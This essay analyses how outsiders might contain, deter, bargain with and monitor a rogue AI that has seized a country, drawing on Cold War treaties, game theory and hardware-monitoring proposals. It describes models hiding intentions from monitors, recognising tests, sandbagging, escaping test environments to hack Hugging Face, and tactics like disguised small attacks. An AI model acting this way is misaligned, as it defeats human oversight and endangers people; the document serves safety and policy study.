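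The auditor's notice named no penalty, so where it worked, fear of punishment may not have been the reason. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of AI incidents that draws on criminology, found nothing in its record that matched classical deterrence, in which an offender anticipates a sanction. It instead compares AI with offenders who respond to penalties by changing how they offend. In the experiment it cites, researchers penalised models for "bad thoughts", and the models kept misbehaving but hid their intentions. A threatened AI in an enclave might likewise work harder at concealment.

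Denial also has a weakness, because an AI that lost nothing when an attack failed could keep trying until one succeeded, just as it could keep trying to send out its weights. Some penalty for failure is therefore worth having, even if nobody knows exactly how much the AI would mind it. Losing a data centre after each attempt would also be a kind of denial, since it would leave the AI with fewer resources for the next one, whatever it wanted.

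Good defences also require knowledge, but outsiders can get it without asking the rogue AI anything. They can have their own AI systems search for ways to attack a power grid or design a pathogen, and then defend against what those systems find. They would miss some methods, perhaps including the one the rogue AI chose. But punishment alone would not protect them from an AI that did not care about losing its data centres, and they might not discover its indifference until it attacked.

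## Agreements without shared human interests

If the outsiders promised to leave an enclave alone and its AI promised not to attack, each side would have to decide whether to believe the other. From 1963 onward, containment depended partly on agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, and some of them lasted for decades, although Kennan had expected little from agreements the Soviets signed.

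### What Washington and Moscow agreed on

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments agreed to set up the "hotline", a direct link between them. It used teleprinters rather than telephones because written messages are harder to misunderstand. The hotline let each side explain a move before the other reacted, though it didn't limit what either could do. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading toward the fighting were going to investigate an Israeli attack on an American ship.

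That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Fallout from an American test had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat in 1954, and researchers had since found radioactive strontium in children's baby teeth. The treaty allowed underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Both moved their tests underground and kept building weapons. The treaty reduced a harm that everyone suffered, without weakening either side's military much.

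The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, produced two agreements in 1972. One limited each country to two missile-defence sites, later cut to one. The reason for limiting defences was that a government that could shoot down the other's retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and the other would build more missiles to get through. The second agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides fitted more, and their warhead totals kept rising.

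President Kennedy had described what made such agreements possible in a speech at American University in June 1963. "We all breathe the same air," he said. "We all cherish our children's future." He also argued that even the most hostile nations will keep those treaties, and only those, that are in their own interest. The agreements fit this second argument well, because Soviet leaders did not have to approve of anything about the United States to want a warning before a war started by accident.

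### The bargain with North Korea

The Agreed Framework, which ended the 1994 crisis over Yongbyon, relied on a different kind of interest. North Korea would freeze its plutonium-producing reactors and the plant that extracted the plutonium, let international inspectors monitor the freeze, and eventually dismantle these facilities. In return, the United States would arrange for two modern reactors less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003, and for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was finished. It also promised formal assurances that it would not threaten or attack North Korea with nuclear weapons, and both governments promised to move toward normal relations.

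Each side says the other broke the deal. The United States says the North secretly pursued uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb. The Framework froze only the plutonium facilities, but it also committed the North to carry out a 1992 agreement with South Korea that banned enrichment. American officials said North Korean diplomats admitted to the programme in October 2002, but the North later denied that they had.

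North Korea complains that the United States had already failed to deliver what it promised. Oil often came late, most sanctions stayed in place for years, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. That January, President George W. Bush had included North Korea in an "axis of evil", which seemed inconsistent with a security assurance.

Both complaints have substance, although the size of the enrichment programme in 2002 is still disputed. In November 2002 the United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

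The deal had frozen Yongbyon for eight years, but its weakness was that the most valuable parts came last. The North would dismantle its plants only as the new reactors neared completion, and full normal relations would come even later. Meanwhile, each side had reason to hold something back in case the other did not perform, and each could point to what the other held back as proof of bad faith. Under the test ban, by contrast, each government stopped its own atmospheric tests and got cleaner air as soon as the other did the same.

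### Three meanings of "shared interests"

People use "shared interests" for at least three different things:

- **The same values.** Both sides want the same outcome for its own sake.
- **Fear of a shared loss.** Each side cares only about itself, but one event would hurt both. The hotline, the test ban and SALT I depended mainly on this.
- **Gains from trade.** Each side has something the other wants more. The Agreed Framework offered oil and reactors for a nuclear freeze.

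Soviet and American parents mostly worried about different children, even though Kennedy's remark about children sounds like an appeal to shared values. Agreement was possible because the same fallout could reach both groups of children.

Nobody could count on a rogue AI to have human values. It would not breathe the air or eat the food that fallout contaminates. It might still fear a nuclear war, which would destroy chip factories and power grids that it needs or hopes to acquire. It would have less to fear from a pandemic, unless it still needed the inhabitants to work for it.

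The outsiders could try to create a loss that both sides would share. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest a "dead hand", a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced chips if humans were losing a war against AI. They think this would harm an AI far more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. The system would do less to deter an AI that could rebuild the factories, and a false alarm would destroy the factories that give the outsiders their lead.

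An AI might also keep the peace because it preferred a guaranteed share of the world's resources to a gamble on all of them. If peace would leave it with the 1% it already has, and war would bring it everything or nothing, its preference would depend on how much it values each extra unit of resources.

| How the AI values resources | It attacks if its chance of victory is above | Share it would accept instead of a 30% chance of victory |
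|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 1% | 30% |
| By the square root of the amount | 10% | 9% |
| In proportion up to 1% of the world's resources, and not at all beyond that | Never | 0.3% |

A reader commenting on *Making deals with early schemers* makes a strong case for offering such deals. An AI whose desire for resources levels off could be satisfied with a very small share of the resources humanity may one day have. But nobody knows which row of the table would describe a rogue AI, and the AI could be certain of its share only if it could trust the outsiders not to take it away later.

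### Lines that both sides can see

Rivals who want to limit a conflict also have to agree on where the limit is. Thomas Schelling pointed out that they can often do this without talking, by settling on something conspicuous, which he called a focal point. For example, people who are offered a prize if they all choose the same positive number without talking tend to choose 1. In the Korean War, American and Chinese soldiers killed each other in large numbers, but neither government extended the war to the other's homeland.

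Goldstein uses a game to explain why such lines matter. Each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by holding back only if it is more than 50% sure the other will do the same, and a focal point can give it that confidence.

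He argues that most of the usual focal points would be missing between humans and AI because they rely on symmetry. A government spares enemy cities partly to protect its own, and treats prisoners decently partly because the enemy holds prisoners too. An AI may have no cities to protect and no captured soldiers to worry about. The norm against using biological weapons would protect only the humans. Distance may not help either. Armies grow weaker far from home, which lets distant powers leave each other alone, but a cyberattack loses no strength with distance.

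Goldstein therefore suggests giving AI systems a physical state of their own, for instance in Antarctica, so that any conflict could centre on its borders. Antarctica has an unmistakable coastline and no permanent human population to take hostage. It is also already covered by a Cold War agreement, the Antarctic Treaty, which bans military bases there. The United States and the Soviet Union were among the twelve countries that signed it in 1959.

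An enclave's border might serve as a clear limit for both sides, since an army crossing it would be as unmistakable as one crossing the line in Korea. With the AI's data centres and power stations as possible targets, each side would have something it could refrain from attacking in exchange for the other's restraint. But a copy of the AI that started up on a rented server abroad would break the agreement without visibly crossing the border.

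The larger problem is that a border limits where the AI may be but not how strong it may become there. A deal over territory can itself shift power, as a bargain over self-improvement can. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whichever side holds it, so neither can safely concede it. Similarly, an AI that accepted an off-switch would be agreeing to become weaker. Recognising an enclave with room for more power stations and data centres would instead shift power towards the AI.

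The outsiders could also demand a cap on the enclave's chips. SALT I shows how such a cap might fail even if both sides obeyed it. The agreement limited missile launchers, so the two governments put more warheads on each missile. An AI could stay within its chip limit, make its software ten times as efficient, and end up with ten times the effective computing power the negotiators had in mind.

### The game in which both sides attack

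Salib and Goldstein instead look to trade as a way to keep peace. They start with a game in which humans and AI each either attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs are invented, and only their order matters.

| One side's choice | Its payoff if the other attacks | Its payoff if the other leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Leave the other alone | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. Containment, in which neither attacks, would give them 3,000 each, but it cannot last in this game. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

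The result depends on a surprise attack having a very high payoff. If good defences cut the attacker's payoff from 5,000 to 2,500, a side that expected the other to remain peaceful would prefer peace too. Deterrence by denial could thus change the game without trade or trust, though each side would still have to believe that the other was not about to attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

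They then test whether humans could keep the peace by promising not to delete the AI or change its goals, while still making it work for them. In their example, humans give up 1,500 of the 5,000 they would gain from a one-sided attack. The AI obeys, since 1,500 is better than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. But the solution is fragile, because the AI must get more than 1,000 and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they would have if they left it alone. If a one-sided attack gained humans 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could meet both conditions. The promise is also hard to believe, because humans would gain by breaking it.

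Trade can make both sides richer. Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. A contract between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other would be useless, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce many small contracts, such as one that exchanges computing time for a vaccine design. In their example, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, and the exchanges can continue as long as neither side attacks. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained from a surprise attack.

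There are two complications. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value people put on later gains, and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds. But if each round is worth *d* times the one before, even endless trade is worth only

3 / (1 − *d*).

Trading for ever is worth more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. If *d* is 0.99, it is worth only 300, so no number of rounds is enough. With one exchange a day, the two sides could discount the future by nearly 20% a year and still prefer trade. With one a month, they could discount it by only about 0.7% a year. The argument therefore holds only if trade is frequent or very valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

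The other complication is that mutual attack remains stable even when trade is worth more, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001 in total, a side should choose it only if it is 99.9% sure that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only 17% sure. Salib and Goldstein recognise that the two sides would still have to coordinate, and think legal rights could help by signalling that humans meant to trade.

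There is also evidence that trade reduces violence between people. A 1999 review counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. In an experiment in Israel, people given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. The link between trade and peace among countries is weaker evidence than the experiment, since peaceful neighbours also find it easier to trade. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

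### Trading with an enclave

Salib and Goldstein have in mind AI systems that are subject to human law, but no foreign court could seize a data centre inside an enclave. The two sides could still make exchanges small enough to need no court to enforce them, since a side that delivered a bad shipment would not get the next one.

A court could also seize whatever the AI owned abroad. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes legal companies for AI agents, called A-corps, and considers the objection that they would give a treacherous AI resources for a later attack. It answers that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that the law can monitor and confiscate what an A-corp holds openly. Property abroad would give an AI confined to an enclave something to lose. But if the AI could spend its money freely, it might also rent servers for its copies, so the outsiders would have to keep the money in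 accounts that paid only for approved goods.

Deciding what to sell is harder, because the AI would probably want chips most, and containment exists partly to deny it chips. During the Cold War the United States sold the Soviet Union large amounts of grain while restricting its access to advanced computers. The outsiders could likewise offer food, medicine and parts for power stations in exchange for research. These goods would help the inhabitants, though the AI would value many of them only while it needed people to work. The outsiders would have to check everything they received, because a hostile AI could hide a flaw in a drug or a computer program.

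### When the AI no longer needs to trade

The strongest objection to peace through trade is that a growing AI may eventually have nothing to gain from people. Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour still gains by paying an accountant $300, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might hire them to maintain its servers so that it could use its computing power for more valuable work.

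Whether an AI has reason to cooperate with humans depends on which resource it is short of. An AI short of chips could gain by employing people, who don't need chips to work. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Even an AI short of chips might not keep the peace. Comparative advantage explains why trading with people is better than ignoring them, but not why it is better than conquering them. The AI in an enclave would already have several million workers. It would need chips from abroad, or the machines to make them, and that need might end once it had its own factory.

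If both sides could predict when trade would stop being worth anything, the peace might collapse long before then. On the last day of worthwhile trade, neither side would have future trade to protect, so both would attack. Knowing this, each would do better to attack the day before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the present. In Salib and Goldstein's model, cooperation emerges only if the number of rounds has no fixed limit. An unknown end date is less damaging, but it still lowers the value of peace. If each round had a 0.1% chance of being the last, all future trade would be worth only about 3,000.

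One proposal would slow the AI's growth by attaching duties to its rights. An AI that wanted to keep its property would have to disclose how it used its computing power, and could not improve itself without human oversight. AI systems would also have no right to copy themselves freely and no broad right to privacy. But a rogue AI in an enclave could already improve itself, make copies, and hide how it used its computing power. Outsiders would not have granted it these powers, so they could not take them away.

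Salib and Goldstein also argue that, in the worst case, AI rights only postpone a war that would otherwise have come at once. That argument is less reassuring for an enclave, because postponement would help whichever side grew faster in the meantime, and income from trade might help the AI grow faster.

### Deals with weaker AIs

Most recent work on bargaining with AI covers an earlier stage. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, from June 2025, considers a misaligned model that is too weak to have a good chance of taking over. The company running the model would offer it compensation for helping to make later, more dangerous models safe. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests also compensating such models for revealing that they are misaligned. It adds that AIs strong enough to take over would probably refuse, because they would have better options.

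The AI in the example country would fall somewhere between these cases, since it could seize one country but perhaps not the world. *Dealmaking (AI)*, a page on LessWrong, lists conditions that a deal usually requires, and an enclave would meet few of them reliably:

- The AI has no decisive advantage. This would be true at first, but might not stay true.
- It believes that humans will keep their word.
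- It thinks humans could detect cheating, which is doubtful when no inspector can enter its data centres.
- Its goals are cheap to satisfy, or humans offer enough. Nobody outside would know how much was enough.

Deals might work better with AIs outside the enclave. Governments could offer an AI related to the rogue one a reward for reporting attempts to recruit it. They could also offer an escaped copy safety and a little computing power if it surrendered. A copy with no money and many pursuers might accept terms that the original would reject. The comment on *Making deals with early schemers* adds that developers could vary the training data between generations, so that successive misaligned models would be less likely to share aims.

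### Offers that an AI could believe

Any such offer has to be credible. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that an AI has difficulty judging whether people are telling it the truth, because they control so much of its situation. A company could easily invent a generous offer to test a model, and the model would have reason to suspect this.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) suggests a partial remedy. A company would mark certain statements with special "honesty tags" and promise not to intentionally deceive its models in them. The policy allows two exceptions. Pretraining text may contain false tagged statements, and the company may test some models on them if it has trained those models to expect this. The company would use the tags rarely so that they kept their meaning.

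An AI in control of a country would be in a stronger position because it could read foreign news and check whether a shipment had arrived. But it might remember how its developers had treated it, or find accounts of how companies had deceived other models in tests. A reputation for honesty would therefore be most useful if companies earned it before any AI seized a country.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends deals that both sides can complete and verify soon over deals that rely on long-term human promises. The Agreed Framework supports this advice. Most of the oil was delivered, though late, but the reactors, which depended on promises stretching over a decade, never were. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes the opposite arrangement, in which an AI behaves well for a fixed period, such as 2026 to 2028, and people pay it afterward,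 once they have checked that it complied and would spend the money acceptably. That might be the best offer available to a model inside a company, but an AI with its own territory could demand payment as it went along.

The largest question is whether the outsiders would destroy the enclave once they could do so easily, and small exchanges cannot settle it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a similar problem between states, namely how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it overwhelming power.

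They identify two obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty for breaking a promise that looks large today may look trivial to a government that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that the people who make a promise may change their minds or leave office. The Agreed Framework ran into the type shift problem. Weeks after American diplomats signed it, Republicans who distrusted the deal won control of Congress, and six years later Bush won the presidency. An AI could have the same problem if it replaced itself with a successor that had different aims.

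Governments often make promises believable by announcing them in public, so that breaking them is embarrassing. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Voters would probably be even more forgiving if the adversary were an AI that had seized a country.

But Patell and Guest also argue that reassurance does not have to be perfect, because an uncertain rival may need only somewhat more confidence to decide against war. The deterrence calculation in the previous section gives the same result. An AI that saw a 10% chance of being left alone would attack if its chance of success were above 5%. If better evidence raised that 10% to 50%, it would attack only if its chance of success were above 25%.

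The most convincing evidence that a side will keep an agreement would be an action that made betrayal difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The outsiders could give up the weapons that threaten the enclave, but they could not then punish an attack by the AI. As a compromise, they could move the weapons far enough away that a strike would take several days to prepare. The AI would no longer have to fear a surprise attack, and the outsiders could still retaliate. But the AI could use the days of preparation to send out copies of itself.

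## Watching the enclave and deciding in time

If the outsiders kept their weapons several days away from readiness, they would need several days' warning before using them. Every version of containment depends on warning, because the containing side has decided not to strike first. Cold War leaders could usually see large military changes coming and often had time to argue about what to do, but people watching an AI-held enclave might have neither advantage.

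### Counting missiles

In the late 1950s, American politicians worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Some official estimates predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and by September 1961 intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four. Satellites were well suited to finding missiles because launch sites took months to build and were hard to hide. In SALT I, both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, so each could count the other's launchers without sending inspectors.

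Satellites work less well against an opponent who knows what they can see. In 1995, American satellites photographed India preparing a nuclear test, and the American ambassador showed Indian officials a picture to persuade them to stop. India called off the test, but its officials had learned what to hide. Before India tested in May 1998, its engineers worked mostly at night and put their equipment back by morning, and the CIA missed the preparations.

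An actual attack would have given much less warning. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia, and detecting it uses up part of that time. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He told them it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radar showed nothing. He later said he had been only about 50% sure. The system had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

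Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm too. But his reasoning depended on knowing roughly what an American attack would look like, and nobody knows that about an attack by an AI. An AI that had read about Petrov might start with a small attack so that people would dismiss it as a false alarm.

President Kennedy had much longer to decide over Cuba. He learned on 16 October 1962 that Soviet missiles were there, and at first he and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing them. After six days of secret argument he announced a naval blockade instead, and on the thirteenth day the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. If Kennedy had acted on the first day, he might well have started a nuclear war. Soviet forces in Cuba also had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans did not know about, and more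 than 40,000 troops rather than the 10,000 or so the Americans had estimated.

### Containment that worked unseen

The watchers can also fail to notice that containment has worked, as happened with Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and kept sanctions in place until inspectors could confirm that it had. The inspectors soon found a nuclear programme much larger than Western intelligence agencies had suspected. That summer Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons and kept few records. It also hid its biological programme until 1995. So by the time Iraq told the truth about its weapons, governments had good reason not to believe it.

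The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for four years. They then carried out more than 700 inspections and found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 anyway. An American-led team of more than a thousand people then searched the country and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had given up its biological programme by the mid-1990s.

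Supporters of the war had other arguments. Smuggling was weakening the sanctions, and the search team concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to restart some programmes once sanctions ended. He also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons, which made it harder to convince Washington that he didn't. But the main public case for the invasion was that he had them, and that was wrong. Governments can go to war because they misjudge what an opponent has, as well as who would win.

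A hypothetical example shows why the inspections changed so few minds. Suppose a government is 90% sure that Iraq has banned weapons, and inspectors then search for months and find none. The less likely the government thinks the inspectors were to find any weapons that existed, the less its confidence should fall.

| Chance that inspectors would have found existing weapons | Confidence that Iraq has them after a search finds none |
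|---|---|
| 95% | 31% |
| 70% | 73% |
| 10% | 89% |

A government that thinks its opponent is very good at hiding things learns almost nothing from a search that finds nothing, and it would be reasonable to think this of a highly capable AI. If research in the enclave stalled, as it does when *r* is below 1, outsiders would see the same quiet buildings as if it were speeding up. They might invade because they could not believe that containment was working, and the AI might be unable to convince them even if it wanted to.

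### What shows from outside

Data centres are easy to watch in some ways. The example country's 200,000 chips would draw about 280 megawatts, and nearly all of that power would leave the buildings as heat, which satellites with thermal cameras can detect. Outsiders could also watch for new power stations, cooling equipment and factories, and track chip shipments towards the border. They could then estimate how many chips the AI had, and would probably notice if the number doubled.

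A small site would be harder to spot. A hidden data centre with 5,000 chips would need about 7 megawatts, which could go unnoticed within the power demand of a large steelworks. But 5,000 chips are 2.5% of the enclave's stock, so missing one such site would not matter much.

Failing to detect software improvements could matter a great deal. In the earlier example, where better software wipes out a 100-to-1 lead in about 40 months, satellites would show the same dozen data centres drawing the same 280 megawatts at the start and end. A big training run can make a data centre's power use rise and fall in a recognisable way, but an AI could smooth this out by running useless calculations during the dips.

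The outsiders might learn more about the AI from what it sold them. The quality of any research they bought from the enclave would show the minimum the AI could do, but it might be capable of more, because an AI that wanted to look weak could sell poor work.

### MIRI's monitoring scheme

The most detailed plan for monitoring AI hardware comes from a proposal to stop anyone from building superintelligence in the first place. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risk of AI destroying humanity, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would work roughly as follows:

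- Intelligence agencies and police find existing chips by combining sales records, power consumption, satellite and thermal images, inspections and tips from whistleblowers.
- Within 120 days, each country moves every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared buildings. It files a register of these chips and updates it at least every 90 days.
- Governments give at least 14 days' notice before chips move. A broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction.
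- Countries place the buildings where inspectors can reach them quickly, for instance within 12 hours of an international airport.
- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

Much of this has precedents. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues say such precedents show that a mechanism is feasible, but not that it would work for AI.

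They recognise a gap in their plan. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. By their figures, a 10²² run takes 16 H100s about a week, so a 10²⁴ run would take about two years on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. After four years of progress at that rate, the same cluster could match that result in about nine days. Sudden advances would be worse. By another estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years of progress at once, and a similar jump might come with little warning. A new method that needed few chips could defeat the scheme altogether.

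Their answer is to restrict research on algorithms as well. They think verification is possible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments could interview them and protect those who reported violations. In an enclave, copies of the AI would do the research. No inspector could interview them in private, and none is likely to defect.

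The treaty's limits would also come too late for an enclave. If the enclave's chips were as fast as H100s and ran at full speed, it could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about an hour and a half. Scher and colleagues themselves say that the world has to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

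Still, the scheme would help if it were already in force when an AI seized a country. The register would show how many chips the AI started with. Inspectors outside the border could look for escaped copies in declared clusters. To use more than 16 chips in one place, a copy would have to hide them or deceive somebody. Outsiders would then know a good deal about the AI's hardware, but little about how well it used that hardware.

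### Studying an earlier copy

The outsiders might have one source of knowledge that Kennan lacked. If a company had kept the AI's weights from before it went rogue, researchers could study that earlier copy directly. They could put it in a simulated crisis a thousand times, change one detail at a time, and see which threats or offers affected its choices. They could also have it look for attacks the rogue AI might try, and prepare defences.

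In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped the isolated environments where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. OpenAI still had a copy because the model had never seized the company's computers. An AI that took over its developer's sites might delete every earlier version it could reach, so someone elsewhere would need to have a copy.

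If a copy of the AI never attacked in 1,000 simulated crises, observers could be fairly certain that it would attack in fewer than about 0.3% of such situations. But an AI that faced one similar decision every day, with a 0.3% chance of attacking each time, would have about a 67% chance of attacking within a year.

Even that assumes the copy behaved in tests as it would outside them. Britain's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts about oversight. Its May 2026 paper, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, notes that leading models are getting better at recognising tests and adjusting their behaviour. An earlier copy of a rogue AI would have a particularly good reason to suspect that researchers were testing it.

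The trend since then has been unfavourable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a model doing something undesirable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes models that can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and can leave things out of their written reasoning when told to. Some also behave differently when someone is monitoring them. These tests covered models under human control, and monitoring still catches a good deal, but researchers studying a hostile copy would rely on the same written reasoning.

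An older copy might be easier to monitor than the AI in the enclave, but the enclave's AI would have changed since the copy was made. It would have learned from experience, rewritten its software and perhaps trained a successor with different aims. After a year or two, researchers might know the copy very well and still be wrong about the AI they were trying to contain. Studying the copy would also be risky, since OpenAI's models got out during tests. Keeping it locked away would be safe, but researchers would have to run it to learn anything, and doing so carelessly could create a second rogue AI outside the border.

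### Which signs to act on

Intelligence agencies judge whether scattered evidence adds up to a threat by listing in advance what an opponent would do before attacking, then watching for those signs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this method to AI. It lists seven indicators, including deception, self-preservation and taking resources without permission, and says that all seven have already appeared in experiments, research or ordinary use. Its scale runs from level 0, at which nobody has observed any of them, to level 5, at which human control has fundamentally failed and corrections do not work.

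An enclave would be at level 5 from its first day, so the scale could not show whether it was becoming more dangerous. Outsiders would need a separate list of warning signs, which might include a first chip factory, data centres moving underground, machines replacing workers at the ports, and the AI losing interest in trade. Each of these would suggest that the AI was starting to need people less or to expect a war.

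Lists of warning signs can mislead people who already expect the worst. In 1981 Soviet intelligence told its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack, such as lights on late in government offices and drives to collect more blood. Some officers doubted that an attack was coming but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them. A new underground data centre in an enclave might mean that the AI was planning a war or that it feared one.

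Governments have also not decided what they would do if the signs appeared. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They add that containment might fail if an AI gained significant resources before anyone detected the danger.

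### Minutes, days and months

Attacks run by AI are already fast. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used its Claude model to do 80% to 90% of the work in a campaign against about thirty organisations. At the campaign's peak, the model made thousands of requests, often several a second. After noticing the campaign, Anthropic took ten days to work out its extent.

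The Hugging Face incident happened faster but took longer to understand. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The Decoder puts the activity at two and a half days, which works out at about one action every 12 seconds. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked its own models to the break-in the next day.

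In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. But the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. The company had about six weeks of warning and made little use of it. Surprise attacks commonly follow this pattern, in which someone has the evidence but it doesn't reach the person who needs it.

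| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Sending a terabyte of weights over one fast fibre connection | 13 minutes |
| Most of the money leaving Binance in the theft of October 2026 | About 20 minutes |
| Long-range missile flight | About 30 minutes |
| Kennedy's first briefing on Cuba to his announcement of the blockade | 6 days |
| Start of the Hugging Face intrusion to OpenAI's identification of its models | 11 days |
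| Hack of Sony Pictures in 2014 to the American government's public accusation of North Korea | 25 days |
| WannaCry cyberattack in 2017 to the same government's public accusation of North Korea | 7 months |

The last two rows probably overstate the delay, because officials often know who is responsible before they say so. The FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft within days. AI should also speed up investigations. But a coalition would have to convince all its members, and some would want proof they could show the public.

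Legislation is slower still, though two members of Congress reacted quickly to the July incident by introducing the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Developers would have to report only incidents outside structured testing, and the July incident began in a test. The power to order a shutdown could stop an AI from seizing territory, but it would be useless afterwards because the developer would no longer control the computers.

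### A robot insurgency in two turns

RAND has tested how officials might handle the first days of such a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from the spring of 2025 with different players. About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were analysts. In each two-hour session, the players acted as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis.

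In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck robots, drones, driverless vehicles, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set one week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, are spreading through computers around the world, and have begun to take over factories. The agents have not communicated with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

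The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move against Taiwan. If terrorists were, they wanted to respond with a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading, which would be hard to do while the United States was preparing to fight China.

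Some measures made sense whoever was to blame. The players wanted to better protect vital infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have entered, and plan how to disable dangerous robots. But they also became more willing to act aggressively when they feared further attacks. In a real crisis, fear would be strongest at the start, when officials knew least about who was responsible.

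The exercise may overstate how well officials would do in a real crisis, because the organisers told them after one week who was responsible. It also can't show how often real governments would choose each response, because there were only four sessions and the scenario changed slightly between them. Its main finding is still persuasive, since the conflict between fighting China and cooperating with it does not depend on who was playing.

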